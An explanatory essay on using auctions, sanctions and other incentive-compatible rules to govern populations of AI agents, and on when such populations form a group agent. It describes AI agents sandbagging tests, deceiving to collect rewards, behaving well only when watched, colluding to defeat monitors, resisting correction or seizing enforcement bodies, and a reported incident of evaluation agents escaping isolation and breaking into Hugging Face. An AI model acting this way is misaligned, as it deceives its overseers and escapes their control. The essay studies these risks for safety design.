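# Steering populations of AI agents with incentive-compatible rules, and whether this avoids a collective agent

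## What are an incentive-compatible institution and a group agent?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running other software, buying things, sending messages and passing parts of a job to other programs. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for. When many agents work alongside each other for different principals, they compete for the same machines, data and customers, and somebody has to decide who gets what. One way is for a designer, who may be a person or a body, to leave the agents' aims as they are and choose rules under which each agent does what the designer wants by pursuing its own interest. The rules and their enforcement together make up an institution.

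Economists have studied such rules since 1960, when Leonid Hurwicz published the first work in what became mechanism design. Philosophers have separately asked when a group of individuals is itself an agent, with its own beliefs and aims. A designer who sets common rules for a population of AI agents needs both literatures.

### One machine, three bidders

Suppose a data centre has one free hour on a machine and three AI agents want it. The hour is worth 10 to agent A, 8 to agent B and 5 to agent C. The designer wants to give the hour to the agent that values it most but cannot see these numbers, and each agent knows only its own. Asking the agents won't help, because each will overstate its value if it isn't charged for doing so.

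So the designer takes sealed bids, gives the hour to the highest bidder and charges the winner its own bid. If A bids its full value of 10, it wins but gains nothing. A lower bid increases its gain if it wins but makes winning less likely, so its best bid depends on its guess about the others. Suppose each agent thinks the others' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12, and expects the others to bid two thirds of their values. A bid of b (up to 8) then beats one rival with a probability proportional to b and both rivals with a probability proportional to b², so A's expected gain is proportional to (10 − b)b². This is largest at b = 6.67, which is two thirds of 10. The same calculation gives bids of 5.33 and 3.33 for the other two, so all three agents bid two thirds of their values, as the others expected.

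A gets the hour here, but only because the guesses happen to agree. If A had believed its rivals were weak and bid 5, B would have won the hour, and 2 units of value would have been lost.

William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) proposed setting the price at the second-highest bid instead. A bids 10, wins, pays 8 and gains 2. *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design* (Blum and Sharma, 2025) proves, by considering two cases, that no bidder can do better than bidding its true value. If the bidder's value is below the highest rival bid, an honest bid loses and costs nothing. A dishonest bid changes the outcome only if it is high enough to win, and then the bidder pays more than the hour is worth to it. For example, B could win by bidding 11, but it would pay 10 for something it values at 8. If the bidder's value is above the highest rival bid, an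 honest bid wins at the rival's price. Bidding higher changes nothing, and bidding lower changes the outcome only if the bidder loses the hour. A still pays 8 if it bids 9, but if it bids 7 it loses the hour and the gain of 2. An agent gains nothing by guessing its rivals' bids, because its own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays.

The argument assumes what economists call private values, meaning that the hour's worth to one agent does not depend on what the others know about it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where each bidder's valuation is a matter of taste. Values for a machine hour are also private if each agent has its own job to run. If all three agents plan to resell the hour at a market price that none of them knows, a rival's bid gives information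 about what the hour is worth, and the two-case proof no longer establishes how to bid.

### Mechanisms and truthful reports

Hurwicz's definition of a mechanism covers far more than auctions. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) describes a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. In the auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the hour and who pays what. The mechanism is the formal core of the institution, which also needs a scheduler that lets only the winner onto the machine, an account that the payment comes from, and someone who deals with cheats.

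A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each agent does best by reporting truthfully and acting as prescribed, given that the others do so too. It is strategy-proof if reporting truthfully is best for each agent whatever the others do. (By the Academy's account, Hurwicz's 1972 notion of incentive compatibility was the stronger property; later economists widened the term.) Vickrey's auction is strategy-proof. Adding a clerk to the auction in which winners pay their own bids makes it incentive-compatible but not strategy-proof. Agents tell the clerk their values, and the clerk bids two thirds of whatever each one reports. Under the beliefs above, an agent does best by telling the clerk the truth, since the clerk already shades the bid. But if A found out that B had reported 8, A would do better to report 8.1 and win at a price of 5.40.

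The clerk example is close to a proof of a general result called the revelation principle. Whatever participants achieve in an equilibrium of some mechanism, they could also achieve in one that asks each of them directly for its private information and makes the truth its best answer. To build the second mechanism, the designer takes the strategies agents used in the first and has the rules carry them out on the agents' behalf. An agent that wanted to lie to the clerk would also have wanted to change its strategy in the original mechanism, and no agent wants to do that in an equilibrium. A designer looking for the best rules can therefore consider only those under which participants do best by telling the truth, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Mechanism design theory*.

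The revelation principle saves a great deal of work, especially in proving that something is impossible. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) gives an example. Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. They name prices at the same moment, and if his is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Erika asks for more than the piano is worth to her and Peter offers less than it is worth to him, so some sales that would benefit both don't happen. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best outcome that simple bidding strategies allow is a sale only when the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to him than to her. That loses seven in sixteen of the worthwhile sales, though these are the ones with the least to gain. Nobody could check every other way of haggling to see whether one would secure all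 the worthwhile sales. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite checked only the truthful direct mechanisms and found that none does if both sides are free to walk away and no outsider adds money. By the revelation principle, no other way of haggling can do so under those conditions either.

The Academy's committee qualifies the principle by cautioning that a mechanism can have several equilibria, and the good one may not come about. Even Vickrey's auction has odd equilibria. If B bids 20 and the others bid 0, B gets the hour for free, and A cannot profitably outbid B, because winning would cost A 20. A would do equally well by bidding honestly.

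### The VCG rule

Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 carried Vickrey's idea over to collective decisions of almost any kind, and the general form, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves or VCG rule, has all three names on it. Each agent reports a value for every possible outcome. The designer picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. Call that total V, and call agent i's own part of it bᵢ. Let V₋ᵢ be the highest total that the other agents could have reached if i had not been there. Agent i then pays

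pᵢ = V₋ᵢ − (V − bᵢ)

The bracket is the total value the others get with i present, so the payment equals the loss i's presence causes them. For the single hour, A pays 8 − (10 − 10) = 8 and B pays 10 − (10 − 0) = 0, as in Vickrey's auction. With two identical hours for sale, A and B each get one and each pay 5, the value C loses by not getting an hour. The rule also works for packages. If C's job needed both hours and was worth 15, A and B would still win because their combined value of 18 exceeds 15, but A would pay 7 and B would pay 5.

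Agent i does best by reporting truthfully. Let vᵢ be the true value of the chosen outcome to agent i. The agent's gain is vᵢ − pᵢ, which equals vᵢ + (V − bᵢ) − V₋ᵢ. Agent i's report cannot change V₋ᵢ. The other two terms add up to its own true value plus everyone else's reported value, which is exactly the sum the designer maximises if i tells the truth. Lying therefore cannot increase the agent's gain and may reduce it.

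The proof covers the case where one agent changes its report while the others' reports stay fixed. It also assumes that the agent, or its principal, values payments and outcomes on one common scale. A human bidder pays money, but an AI agent's payment could be its principal's money, its own computing time or permissions, or reward in training. Whether the agent values these as the formula assumes is an empirical question. The payments also don't generally add up to what the designer needs to spend, and sharing a surplus among the participants removes their incentive to be truthful, as the Academy's committee notes. Blum and Sharma add that the best outcome can be too hard to compute when packages are involved.

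### Matching without payments

Sometimes a designer cannot charge participants, which severely limits the rules available. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if participants may rank the outcomes in any order, and there are at least three possible outcomes, the only strategy-proof rule is dictatorship: one participant, fixed in advance, always gets its favourite. Better rules are possible when preferences are more restricted, as when three agents must divide three tasks and each cares only which task it gets. The classic procedure for such problems is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962.

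Let each task have an owner who ranks the agents, while the agents rank the tasks:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | translation | debugging | archiving |
| Agent B | debugging | translation | archiving |
| Agent C | translation | debugging | archiving |
| Owner of translation | B | A | C |
| Owner of debugging | A | B | C |
| Owner of archiving | A | B | C |

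Each agent proposes to its first-choice task. An owner with several proposals tentatively holds the best one and refuses the rest, and each refused agent proposes to the next task on its list. Here A and C both propose to translation, whose owner holds A and refuses C. B proposes to debugging. C then proposes to debugging too, but the owner prefers B, so C ends up with archiving. With no proposals left to make, the held offers become final. The result is stable, meaning that no agent and owner would both rather have each other than the partners they got.

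An agent on the proposing side can't do better than to report its true preferences, whatever anyone else does, as Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981 and Alvin Roth in 1982. If owners committed immediately, an agent that wasted its first proposal on a popular task might find its second choice already taken by a rival whom the owner likes less, so it could do better by aiming lower. Because owners only hold offers, a late proposal can still displace an early one, and an agent loses nothing by trying for its favourite first.

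The side that receives proposals has no such guarantee. Suppose the owner of translation pretends to prefer C to A. The owner then holds C and rejects A, who goes to debugging and displaces B. B then proposes to translation, and the owner drops C for B, the owner's true first choice, so the owner gains by lying. Roth also showed that no procedure that always produces a stable match can make truthful reporting the best choice for both sides, so a designer who uses deferred acceptance has to decide whether the agents' honesty or the task owners' honesty matters more.

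### When a group is itself an agent

In all these cases several participants bring about a joint result. Does that make them one agent? The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give three conditions for agency in *Group Agency* (2011), which Dai (2024) quotes in full in *Beyond Personhood*. An agent has states that represent how things are in its environment, states that motivate it by specifying how it requires things to be, and the capacity to process both so that it intervenes whenever the environment fails to match what the motivating states specify. None of these conditions concerns what the agent is made of. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) holds that agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", and suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence.

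For example, a committee might decide which AI agents can read a hospital's records. Its minutes record the findings it has adopted, such as that a certain agent leaked data in March. Its terms of reference set the goal of having no leaks. It can withdraw an agent's access, and does so when a finding shows a leak. This committee meets all three conditions as long as its findings don't contradict one another, which majority voting alone cannot guarantee. A committee that meets only once, to vote on a single question, is a much weaker candidate for a group agent, because hardly anything persists at the group level for it to act on.

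A firm is a clear example of a group agent. It has accounts and forecasts, targets, and staff who change prices when sales fall short. Peter French located its agency in what he called the corporation's internal decision structure, the chart of offices and the decision rules that turn many people's acts into one corporate decision. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) traces this idea from French to List. List allows for deep conflict and power struggles inside a group agent, as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does.

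A crowd of buyers is the first example that the conditions exclude. When thousands of people buy graphics chips, the price goes up. One might say that the price represents scarcity, and economists since Friedrich Hayek have argued that prices gather information that no single trader has. The crowd still fails the second condition, because each buyer wants chips but nothing in the crowd specifies how the chip market ought to be, and the buyers don't act together to correct it. List says much the same of pedestrians in a street, workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. The strikers and the villagers are coordinated and may even share intentions, but he still attributes the agency to the individuals. Such a collection is an aggregate, which has joint effects but no beliefs or aims of its own.

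Some philosophers deny that even a firm is a group agent. Manuel Velasquez, whose objection Fourie calls the strongest sustained one, holds that only conscious minds literally have intentions and that a group has them merely "as if". List's reply, in effect, is that economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and that this gives us a provisional reason to take their agency as real, much as we accept gravity because physics relies on it. Velasquez's objection is harder to apply when the members are AI agents, because it contrasts members who have minds with a group that has none, and whether a language model has intentions in his strict sense is also an open question. If neither the members nor the group have them, his distinction gives no reason to worry about the members and ignore the group.

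### Two ways to test for agency

List and Pettit's test for agency is functional. An agent must have states that function as representations and motivations, and machinery that acts on them. Daniel Dennett's rival test is behavioural. He counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an agent. Taking the intentional stance means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. List accepts successful prediction of this kind as good evidence of agency, but denies that agency consists in it.

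The difference matters for the three bidders. Suppose Vickrey's auction runs every hour, with new jobs each time. A, B and C each represent and pursue only their own jobs, but the hour always goes to the job worth most. An observer who sees only who gets the machine could predict this by treating the three as a single agent that wants to get the most out of the machine. On a quick reading of the behavioural test, the three would pass.

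Dennett's word "voluminously" requires more than one successful prediction, though, and a disturbance would probably make the two tests agree again. If the auction broke down, a single agent trying to get the most out of the machine would look for another way to find the most valuable job, whereas three separate bidders would each look for another machine.

The most obvious way to get one coordinated result from many AI agents is to give them a common goal, a common memory and a chain of command. By List and Pettit's conditions, this comes close to creating a group agent, whose aims might differ from the designer's. Checking the members one by one might not reveal the difference, since on List's account a group agent is a new locus of agency, and what it does is not simply what its members do. The auction suggests how mechanism design might avoid this problem, because the machine goes to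 its best use although no bidder wants that result or knows enough to bring it about. Current proposals for governing AI agents through markets and sanctions are meant to achieve the same kind of coordination on a far larger scale, without creating one large agent that has its own aims. Whether they can is still uncertain, because something has to run the rules. A program that collects reports from every agent, picks the outcome that scores highest on a stated objective and then enforces it already looks rather like something that has representations and motivations and can act.

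## Who proposes to govern AI agents this way, and how would it work?

Computer scientists were designing markets and rules for programs decades before language models existed. In 1988 Mark Miller and K. Eric Drexler proposed that programs on a shared computer buy processor time and storage from each other instead of having a central scheduler allocate them. A useful program would earn enough to keep running, and one that used too much memory would run out of money to rent it. In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin studied how to keep agents from lying when they bargain. In one example, two delivery agents swap letters before setting out to shorten both their trips, and an agent may get a better deal by hiding a letter or inventing one. They worked out for which kinds of task, and under which bargaining rules, an agent gains nothing from such lies.

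In 1995, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed governing agents with social laws instead of prices. These laws forbid certain actions outright, as traffic laws do. For example, robots on a grid might have to drive left in even rows and right in odd ones, which prevents collisions without any negotiation. The law must still let every robot get where it needs to go, and finding such a law is computationally hard in general. A law also works only if the robots obey it, which is easy to arrange when one designer builds them all. Other researchers developed electronic institutions for agents from different builders. A designer uses ISLANDER, a program from 2002, to specify the roles and permitted steps of an interaction. AMELI, from 2004, then mediates between the running agents and penalises violations. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues trace their proposal to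 this work.

In most of the early work, the designer could assume the agents' aims were known, because people had programmed them in. A language model's aims, to the extent it has any, come from its training, and nobody can look them up in its code. The recent proposals all have to account for this, though they differ on how much it matters.

### Auctions from equal budgets

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, expect AI agents to form a vast economy of their own by accident, and would prefer it to be designed. In their main proposal, every user receives the same amount of a special currency, regardless of real wealth, and the user's agent uses it to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. An auction passes his "envy test" if no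 participant ends up preferring another's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

Suppose two agents have 100 credits each, and a platform is selling ten machine hours and ten database searches. Agent A's user values an hour at 3 and a search at 1, while agent B's user values an hour at 1 and a search at 3. Prices adjust until everything sells. At 10 credits each, A buys all the hours and B buys all the searches, and neither would want to swap.

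But A can do better by lying. If it bids as though a search were worth twice as much as an hour, the price of an hour falls to 6.67 credits and the price of a search rises to 13.33. A still gets all ten hours and has enough left for 2.5 searches, while B can afford only 7.5. This result also passes the envy test when judged by the users' true values, so the test does not detect the lie.

A could not have lowered its own price like this in Vickrey's auction. With thousands of buyers, each would have little influence on prices, but in a small market skilled bidders have an advantage. The scheme is meant to make up for the unequal abilities of people's agents, but Tomašev and colleagues concede that more capable agents may still bid better and get more out of what they buy. Equal budgets also give people a reason to pose as several users. The proposed defence is to require proof, such as an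 iris scan, that each account belongs to a different person.

The special currency is also meant to contain accidents. Fast-trading programs probably caused the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices suddenly collapsed, and a crash among AI agents could spread to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "permeability" for how much the agent and human economies affect each other. A separate currency with supervised exchange would lower it. They don't want to lower it to zero, because an agent economy with no effect on the outside world would be useless. No single firm or government can set the level, because it depends on what all the others allow.

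The same currency could also pay agents for progress towards a public goal, such as slowing climate change. In such a "mission economy", people would first choose the goal democratically, and public bodies would have to take an active part. The main difficulty is measuring progress. An agent that earns credits for every tree it reports as planted has a reason to inflate its reports, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that advanced agents may use deception to collect rewards without doing the work. They still think it may be easier to align agents with one clearly stated mission than with human values in general.

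They cite *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) as an early design of the machinery. It borrows from online advertising, where programs bid for each advertising slot in less than a tenth of a second while the web page loads. In Agent Exchange, a user describes a task, and "hubs", which each manage a team of agents, bid for it. In one example, three hubs offer to arrange a business trip to Beijing on a budget of $3,000. The platform scores the bids on price, quality, time and risk, and the runner-up's score determines the payment.

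Yang and colleagues suggest dividing the winning team's proceeds among its members by the Shapley value. This pays each agent the average amount it would add across every order in which the members could join one at a time. Suppose a planning agent could earn 4 alone, a coding agent could earn 2, and together they earn 10. The planner adds 4 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so it gets 6. The coder adds 2 or 6, so it gets 4.

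Yang and colleagues call such payments strategy-proof, but the formula doesn't make them so. It uses what every possible team could have earned, so an agent can raise its own share by exaggerating what it could earn. For example, the planner gets 7 if it convinces the platform that it could earn 6 alone. Their simulation doesn't test for this problem, because they assumed that agents report their abilities honestly.

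### Market rules as one layer of defence

Later that year, much of the same Google DeepMind group turned from fairness to safety in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any task humans routinely do, first appears as a network of narrower agents. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third run the analysis for a financial report that none could produce alone. The group calls a network that could do all routine human tasks this way a "patchwork AGI", and worries about it because no developer would have built or tested the whole. In 2019, Drexler, who had proposed computational markets in 1988, argued for a similar picture of AI as many limited services.

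Market design is the first of their four layers of defence. The others are safety standards for each agent, monitoring and outside regulation. One market rule is a tax on agents that clutter a shared database. An agent pays a high fee if 95 per cent of the text it uploads is already there, because the duplication makes searching slower and less accurate for everybody else, while an agent with new and verifiable material pays little. As under the VCG rule, an agent pays for the harm it does to others, but here nobody reports that harm in a bid, so a program has to estimate it from measures such as the similarity between texts.

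Another rule requires a deposit before an agent takes on a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool. Each agent would have an identity tied to its legal owner, so there would always be someone to hold responsible.

Competition could undermine all this, because safety checks take time and computing power, and careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues would issue safety certificates that let certified agents charge more, but they admit that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance. Perhaps for that reason, several of their market rules don't rely on incentives. These rules are closer to Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws than to an auction. Circuit breakers, for example, halt trading when activity spikes,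 and barriers between sub-markets stop an agent that runs code from directly calling one that holds data.

### The governance graph

Pierucci and colleagues, most of them in Rome, rely mainly on penalties. Their institution is a graph whose nodes are legal states, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and arrows show the permitted transitions between them. An agent's state determines which actions it may take. The smallest version has two states and about three settings: what counts as a violation, how long a suspension lasts and what a suspended agent may not do. This version imposes the same penalty for a small slip as for systematic fraud, and an aggressive agent may find violations worth an occasional suspension. A four-state version can escalate penalties gradually and give agents ways to regain good standing, but it has at least eighteen settings to get right.

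A public document called the manifest lists the rules. It might include "Selling agents must not exchange price plans while an auction is open, or else they lose access for a day." In the terminology of the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, the penalty in the last clause makes this a rule rather than a norm. Pierucci and colleagues argue that whatever a model learns from its training or prompt is a norm, which it may override under pressure, and that the graph supplies the penalty. A component called the Oracle compares the agents' logs and messages with the manifest. When the Oracle finds a violation, another component, the Controller, moves the agent to a worse state. Neither component examines the agent's internal workings, so the same graph can govern both language models and simple trading programs.

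The formal core is a subtraction:

uᵢᴵ(a) = uᵢ(a) − Sᵢ(a)

Here *a* stands for what all the agents do, uᵢ(a) is what agent i would gain from it without the institution, and Sᵢ(a) is the sanction. Suppose two sellers earn 10 each if both keep the rules and 9 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 14 and the other earns 3. A sanction of 5 reduces the lone cheat's 14 to 9, so neither seller gains by cheating while the other keeps the rules.

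Pierucci and colleagues conclude that compliance becomes each agent's dominant strategy, its best choice whatever the others do, but their proof shows only that the rules are incentive-compatible. If a seller expects its rival to cheat, cheating brings it 4 (9 minus the sanction of 5) and honesty only 3, so mutual cheating is also an equilibrium. Removing that equilibrium takes a sanction of more than 6. The sanction must be larger still if the Oracle misses violations. If it catches only half of them, the average penalty is half the sanction, and deterring even a lone cheat takes a sanction of more than 8. The same group has also tested in simulated markets whether agents can defeat the Oracle together.

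The graph's designers see its ability to scale as its main attraction. Checking every pair among 1,000 agents for harmful interactions takes 499,500 checks, whereas the graph needs only one check, plus tracking of each agent's state. But that check includes whether sanctions exceed the gains from cheating, and those gains depend on the agents and their opportunities. The sanctions may therefore need recalculating when a much more capable agent arrives.

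Pierucci and colleagues publish everything, so that agents can work out in advance that they wouldn't gain by cheating. The DeepMind researchers would keep the triggers for intervention secret, because an agent that knows the exact threshold can stay just below it. Both sides have a point. Agents must know about a penalty to be deterred by it, so a designer could publish the penalties and keep the detection methods secret, much as tax authorities do.

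### Competing modules inside one system

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes a market inside a single AI system. Five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, compete for limited computing resources. A module's share rises with what it contributes and falls with the trouble it causes the others. For example, a made-up answer might satisfy the user with little effort. If it contradicts stored facts, the knowledge module registers the conflict and the modules that produced the answer lose resources in later rounds, until they do better by working out the truth than by making things up. Humans choose the modules, set how strongly each one restrains the others, and watch for warning signs, such as the rules module's share falling towards zero.

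A falsehood that contradicts nothing stored would escape the penalty. Chai also grants that the modules might settle on bland answers that leave none of them worse off, which would be stable but useless.

This proposal differs from the others because the participants are parts of one system and Chai wants them to stay that way. If the design works, a population can use competition and internal prices and still be a single agent, so a market among the members doesn't by itself guarantee that they remain separate.

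### Credits for reviewing

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, draws less on mechanism design than on Ostrom's studies of how communities look after shared resources and on philosophers who ask what makes a group's judgments reliable. His test case is scientific research by AI agents, which can write papers much faster than anyone can check them. Under his "evaluate-to-publish" rule, an agent's operator earns credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions and spends them to submit papers. A paper that takes more checking requires more credits. Törnberg holds operators accountable because an agent in bad standing could otherwise disappear and return as a fresh copy.

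This rule applies the first of seven principles, that those who use a shared resource should contribute to it. The other six deal mostly with power and information. Editors have to earn their authority by making good decisions, and authors can appeal. Reviewers judge a finding's soundness separately from its importance. They come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and they record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. Published claims remain open to correction, humans decide what the research is for, and the rules change in response to how agents react to them.

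Törnberg treats the principles as hypotheses because they may not work as intended. For example, the credit rule gives operators a reason to produce many reviews but not necessarily good ones, and two operators could agree to approve each other's work. He suggests reviewing the reviews, but this only helps if the second reviewers are more honest than the first. He therefore wants experiments that compare matched populations of agents under different rules. He also runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents with machine-readable rules and a public log of decisions, which he presents as an illustration of the approach.

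### What counts as payment?

These proposals use three kinds of incentives to reward or punish an AI agent. The first is money, which goes to or comes from the agent's principal because the agent has none of its own. The second is resources and permissions, such as computing time or the right to submit a paper, which determine what the agent can do. The third is reward in training, which changes the model itself.

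| Proposal | What changes hands | Who pays | Kind of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues, *Virtual Agent Economies* | Special currency for machine time, data and priority | Users, from equal budgets | Resources; money too if users can exchange the currency |
| Yang and colleagues | Fees for completed tasks | Users | Money |
| Tomašev and colleagues, *Distributional AGI Safety* | Taxes, deposits, access to the market | Agents and their owners | Money and permissions |
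| Pierucci and colleagues | Fines, permitted actions, examples for training | Agents that break the rules | Money or permissions; training as an extension |
| Chai | Shares of computing resources | Modules that harm others | Resources |
| Törnberg | Credits towards submitting papers | Operators, by reviewing | Permissions |

A $100 fine has no direct effect on a program. It works if the principal cares about losing the money and responds by instructing, adjusting or replacing the agent, or if the agent already tries to protect its principal's money. A suspension stops the agent whatever its goals, but the threat of suspension only works on an agent that plans ahead and has some use for its permissions. Training can change a model's behavior even where nobody enforces rules, but a designer can use it only on models whose developers cooperate.

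Pierucci and colleagues sketch a way to add training to the graph. They would record how agents behave once the sanctions have made compliance worthwhile, and then train a new model on the records. They call this reinforcement learning through institutional feedback, but the training step they describe is imitation, because the new model copies behaviour that the sanctions shaped and never receives the sanctions as a reward. The records contain the agents' actions but not their reasons. The new model also learns the institutional setting along with the behaviour, so it might learn to behave well only where an Oracle is watching.

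### Do the rules replace trust in the agents' values?

Pierucci and colleagues go furthest in this direction. In their view, an agent may keep any goals, even a preference for deceiving people, as long as it doesn't gain overall from misconduct. They say their framework complements reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, but they also write that "we cannot rely on internalized values". The two statements are compatible if training is useful but the system's safety must not depend on it.

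*Distributional AGI Safety*, by contrast, requires every agent to be individually aligned before it may trade. Chai and Törnberg also want the rules in addition to individual alignment. Chai calls institutions and RLHF complements, and Törnberg argues that aligning individual models will not be enough, without calling it unnecessary.

The choice matters most when an agent finds something harmful to do that the rules don't cover. If only penalties hold it back, nothing stops it from exploiting a gap in the manifest. If it also has decent values, the gap does damage only when those fail too. Suppose the rules and the agents' values each fail to prevent one harmful act in ten. Together they let through one in a hundred if they fail independently, and the DeepMind paper's case for layers rests on failures being largely uncorrelated. That may be too hopeful for the agents that matter most, because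 an agent clever enough to fake good values in a test may also be clever enough to evade the market's monitors. The combined figure would then be closer to one in ten.

Pierucci and colleagues sensibly avoid relying on agents' values, since testers cannot verify them in a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and observed conduct is easier to judge. Yet a sanction works only if the agent would rather avoid it, so even rules said to work for any goals depend on some assumption about those goals. Bergemann, Koh and Morris have formally studied what a designer can achieve without knowing agents' goals.

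### Is a collective agent a danger or a goal?

*Virtual Agent Economies* treats the group agent as a legal device. When a coordinated system of agents does harm and nobody can tell which member was responsible, the law could hold the whole system liable, as it does with a corporation. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by much the same authors, treats such a group mainly as a danger. Such a "patchwork AGI" might outcompete everyone else, resist correction and even take over the bodies that enforce the rules. The paper proposes monitoring the network of interactions for stable, tightly connected clusters and preventing any group from gathering too much power. Pierucci and colleagues worry about agents colluding, whether or not the colluders form a group agent.

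Törnberg hopes to use good institutions to turn populations of AI agents into "capable, reliable and accountable collectives". He begins with an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They shared discoveries, divided up tasks and did things they probably could not have done alone. About 700 of them also helped break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation worked. Törnberg takes this as evidence of both the promise and the danger of collective intelligence.

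Under Törnberg's plan, a research community would keep a common record of what it holds to be true, direct its efforts towards set goals and correct its own mistakes. This comes close to meeting List and Pettit's conditions for agency, although Törnberg doesn't call the community a group agent. It might also trigger the alarms in the DeepMind paper, since it would be a stable cluster of agents that regularly solves problems no member could solve alone.

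Both sides value what agents can do together and want humans in charge, but they differ over what to look for. The DeepMind paper proposes monitoring a group's structure, resources and abilities, which may give an early warning but would also flag a successful collective that does exactly as people ask. Törnberg would ask whether the group still pursues the objectives that people have authorised. That test would not flag an obedient collective, but someone has to find out what the group is actually pursuing, and the agents in the OpenAI evaluation had developed shared objectives that nobody had given them.

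## What can a designer achieve without knowing the agents' aims or abilities?

A designer who relies on sanctions has to know roughly what agents would gain by cheating, but the aims and abilities of language models are often unknown. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary and purely theoretical paper, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) work out what rules can achieve without this knowledge. They treat an agent's aims and abilities as private information, like a bidder's value for the machine hour in Vickrey's auction. Unlike a bidder, an AI agent also acts after reporting this information, and it may not act as the rules prescribe.

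### An agent's type

Bergemann and colleagues call a complete description of an agent its type. A type consists of the agent's possible actions, its preferences over actions and their circumstances, its beliefs about the world, and the information it will receive before it acts. For example, an agent that maintains software can write patches and perhaps release them to users. It may want its patches released quickly, believe that one in ten is faulty, and be able to run a test that finds some of the faults. When there are several agents, a type also includes beliefs about the other agents' types, about what those agents believe, and so on without end.

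Saying that an agent has "preferences" implies little about its inner life. If its choices are stable and consistent, an observer can describe it as if it were maximising something, which is all the mathematics requires. If a model's choices change with the wording of its prompt, the results apply to the combination of model and prompt.

The agent first reports a type, and the rules assign the agent a plan that prescribes an action for each piece of information it might learn. The agent then learns this information, acts, and receives a reward in addition to whatever it gets from the action itself. This reward can be a training signal or a permission, and an infinitely negative reward represents a ban.

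A test result or a record from a trial period also counts as a report. A model that fails a test on purpose (known as sandbagging) in effect underreports its ability. A model can also mislead without planning to. If developers keep retraining the models they catch misbehaving, they select for models that behave well only when watched.

### Abilities can be hidden but not faked

In the theory, an agent can understate its abilities by failing tests on purpose but cannot overstate them, because it cannot pass a test that is beyond it. The idea comes from Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, who studied in 1986 how evidence limits the lies people can tell. The tests must be secure, because an agent that steals the answers can fake an ability. Tests provide no such evidence about aims, since two agents with the same abilities but different aims can give the same answers to every question about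 what they want.

Suppose an agent buys parts for repair jobs, and the right amount to spend on each job is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. The agent knows the right amount but wants to spend more. The designer doesn't know it and can only set a spending limit. Suppose also that the designer's loss grows with the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount. The best limit is then £900 if the agent would overspend by £100, and £500 if it would overspend by £500.

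Now suppose the agent may be either weak, which means it can't handle orders above £600, or strong, which means it can handle any order. If a weak agent overspends by £500 and a strong one by £100, the designer can give the weak agent a limit of £500 and the strong agent a limit of £900. The strong agent has no reason to pretend to be weak, and the weak agent would like the higher limit but can't pass the test for it. So the designer does as well as if it knew everything about the agent.

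If strong agents are the ones that overspend by £500, the designer would like to limit them to £500 and let weak agents spend up to £600, the most they can handle. But then a strong agent would fail the test on purpose to get the £600 limit. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if overspending always rises with ability, testing is no better for the designer than a single limit for everyone. The value of testing therefore depends on whether stronger models are better or worse aligned, which the designer in this example has to know in advance.

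### Honesty and obedience

Because agents act after they report, the rules have to get them both to report honestly and to follow the plan. Achieving each separately isn't enough. Suppose releasing its own code is worth 5 to an agent, but the designer wants people to release it instead. An agent that shows in a test that it can release code gets a reward of 3 for leaving this to people and a fine of 6 for doing it anyway. An agent that fails the test gets nothing, and nobody watches it, because the designer assumes it can't release code.

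A capable agent gets 3 if it is honest and obeys, 0 if it lies and then obeys, and −1 if it is honest and then disobeys. But it gets 5 if it fails the test on purpose and then releases the code. The designer can prevent this by making every agent subject to the fine, whatever its test result. This reduces the 5 to −1 and doesn't lower the payoff of an agent that really can't release code.

When both requirements are met, the revelation principle still holds, so the designer need only consider rules under which agents do best by reporting their types honestly and following a plan within their abilities.

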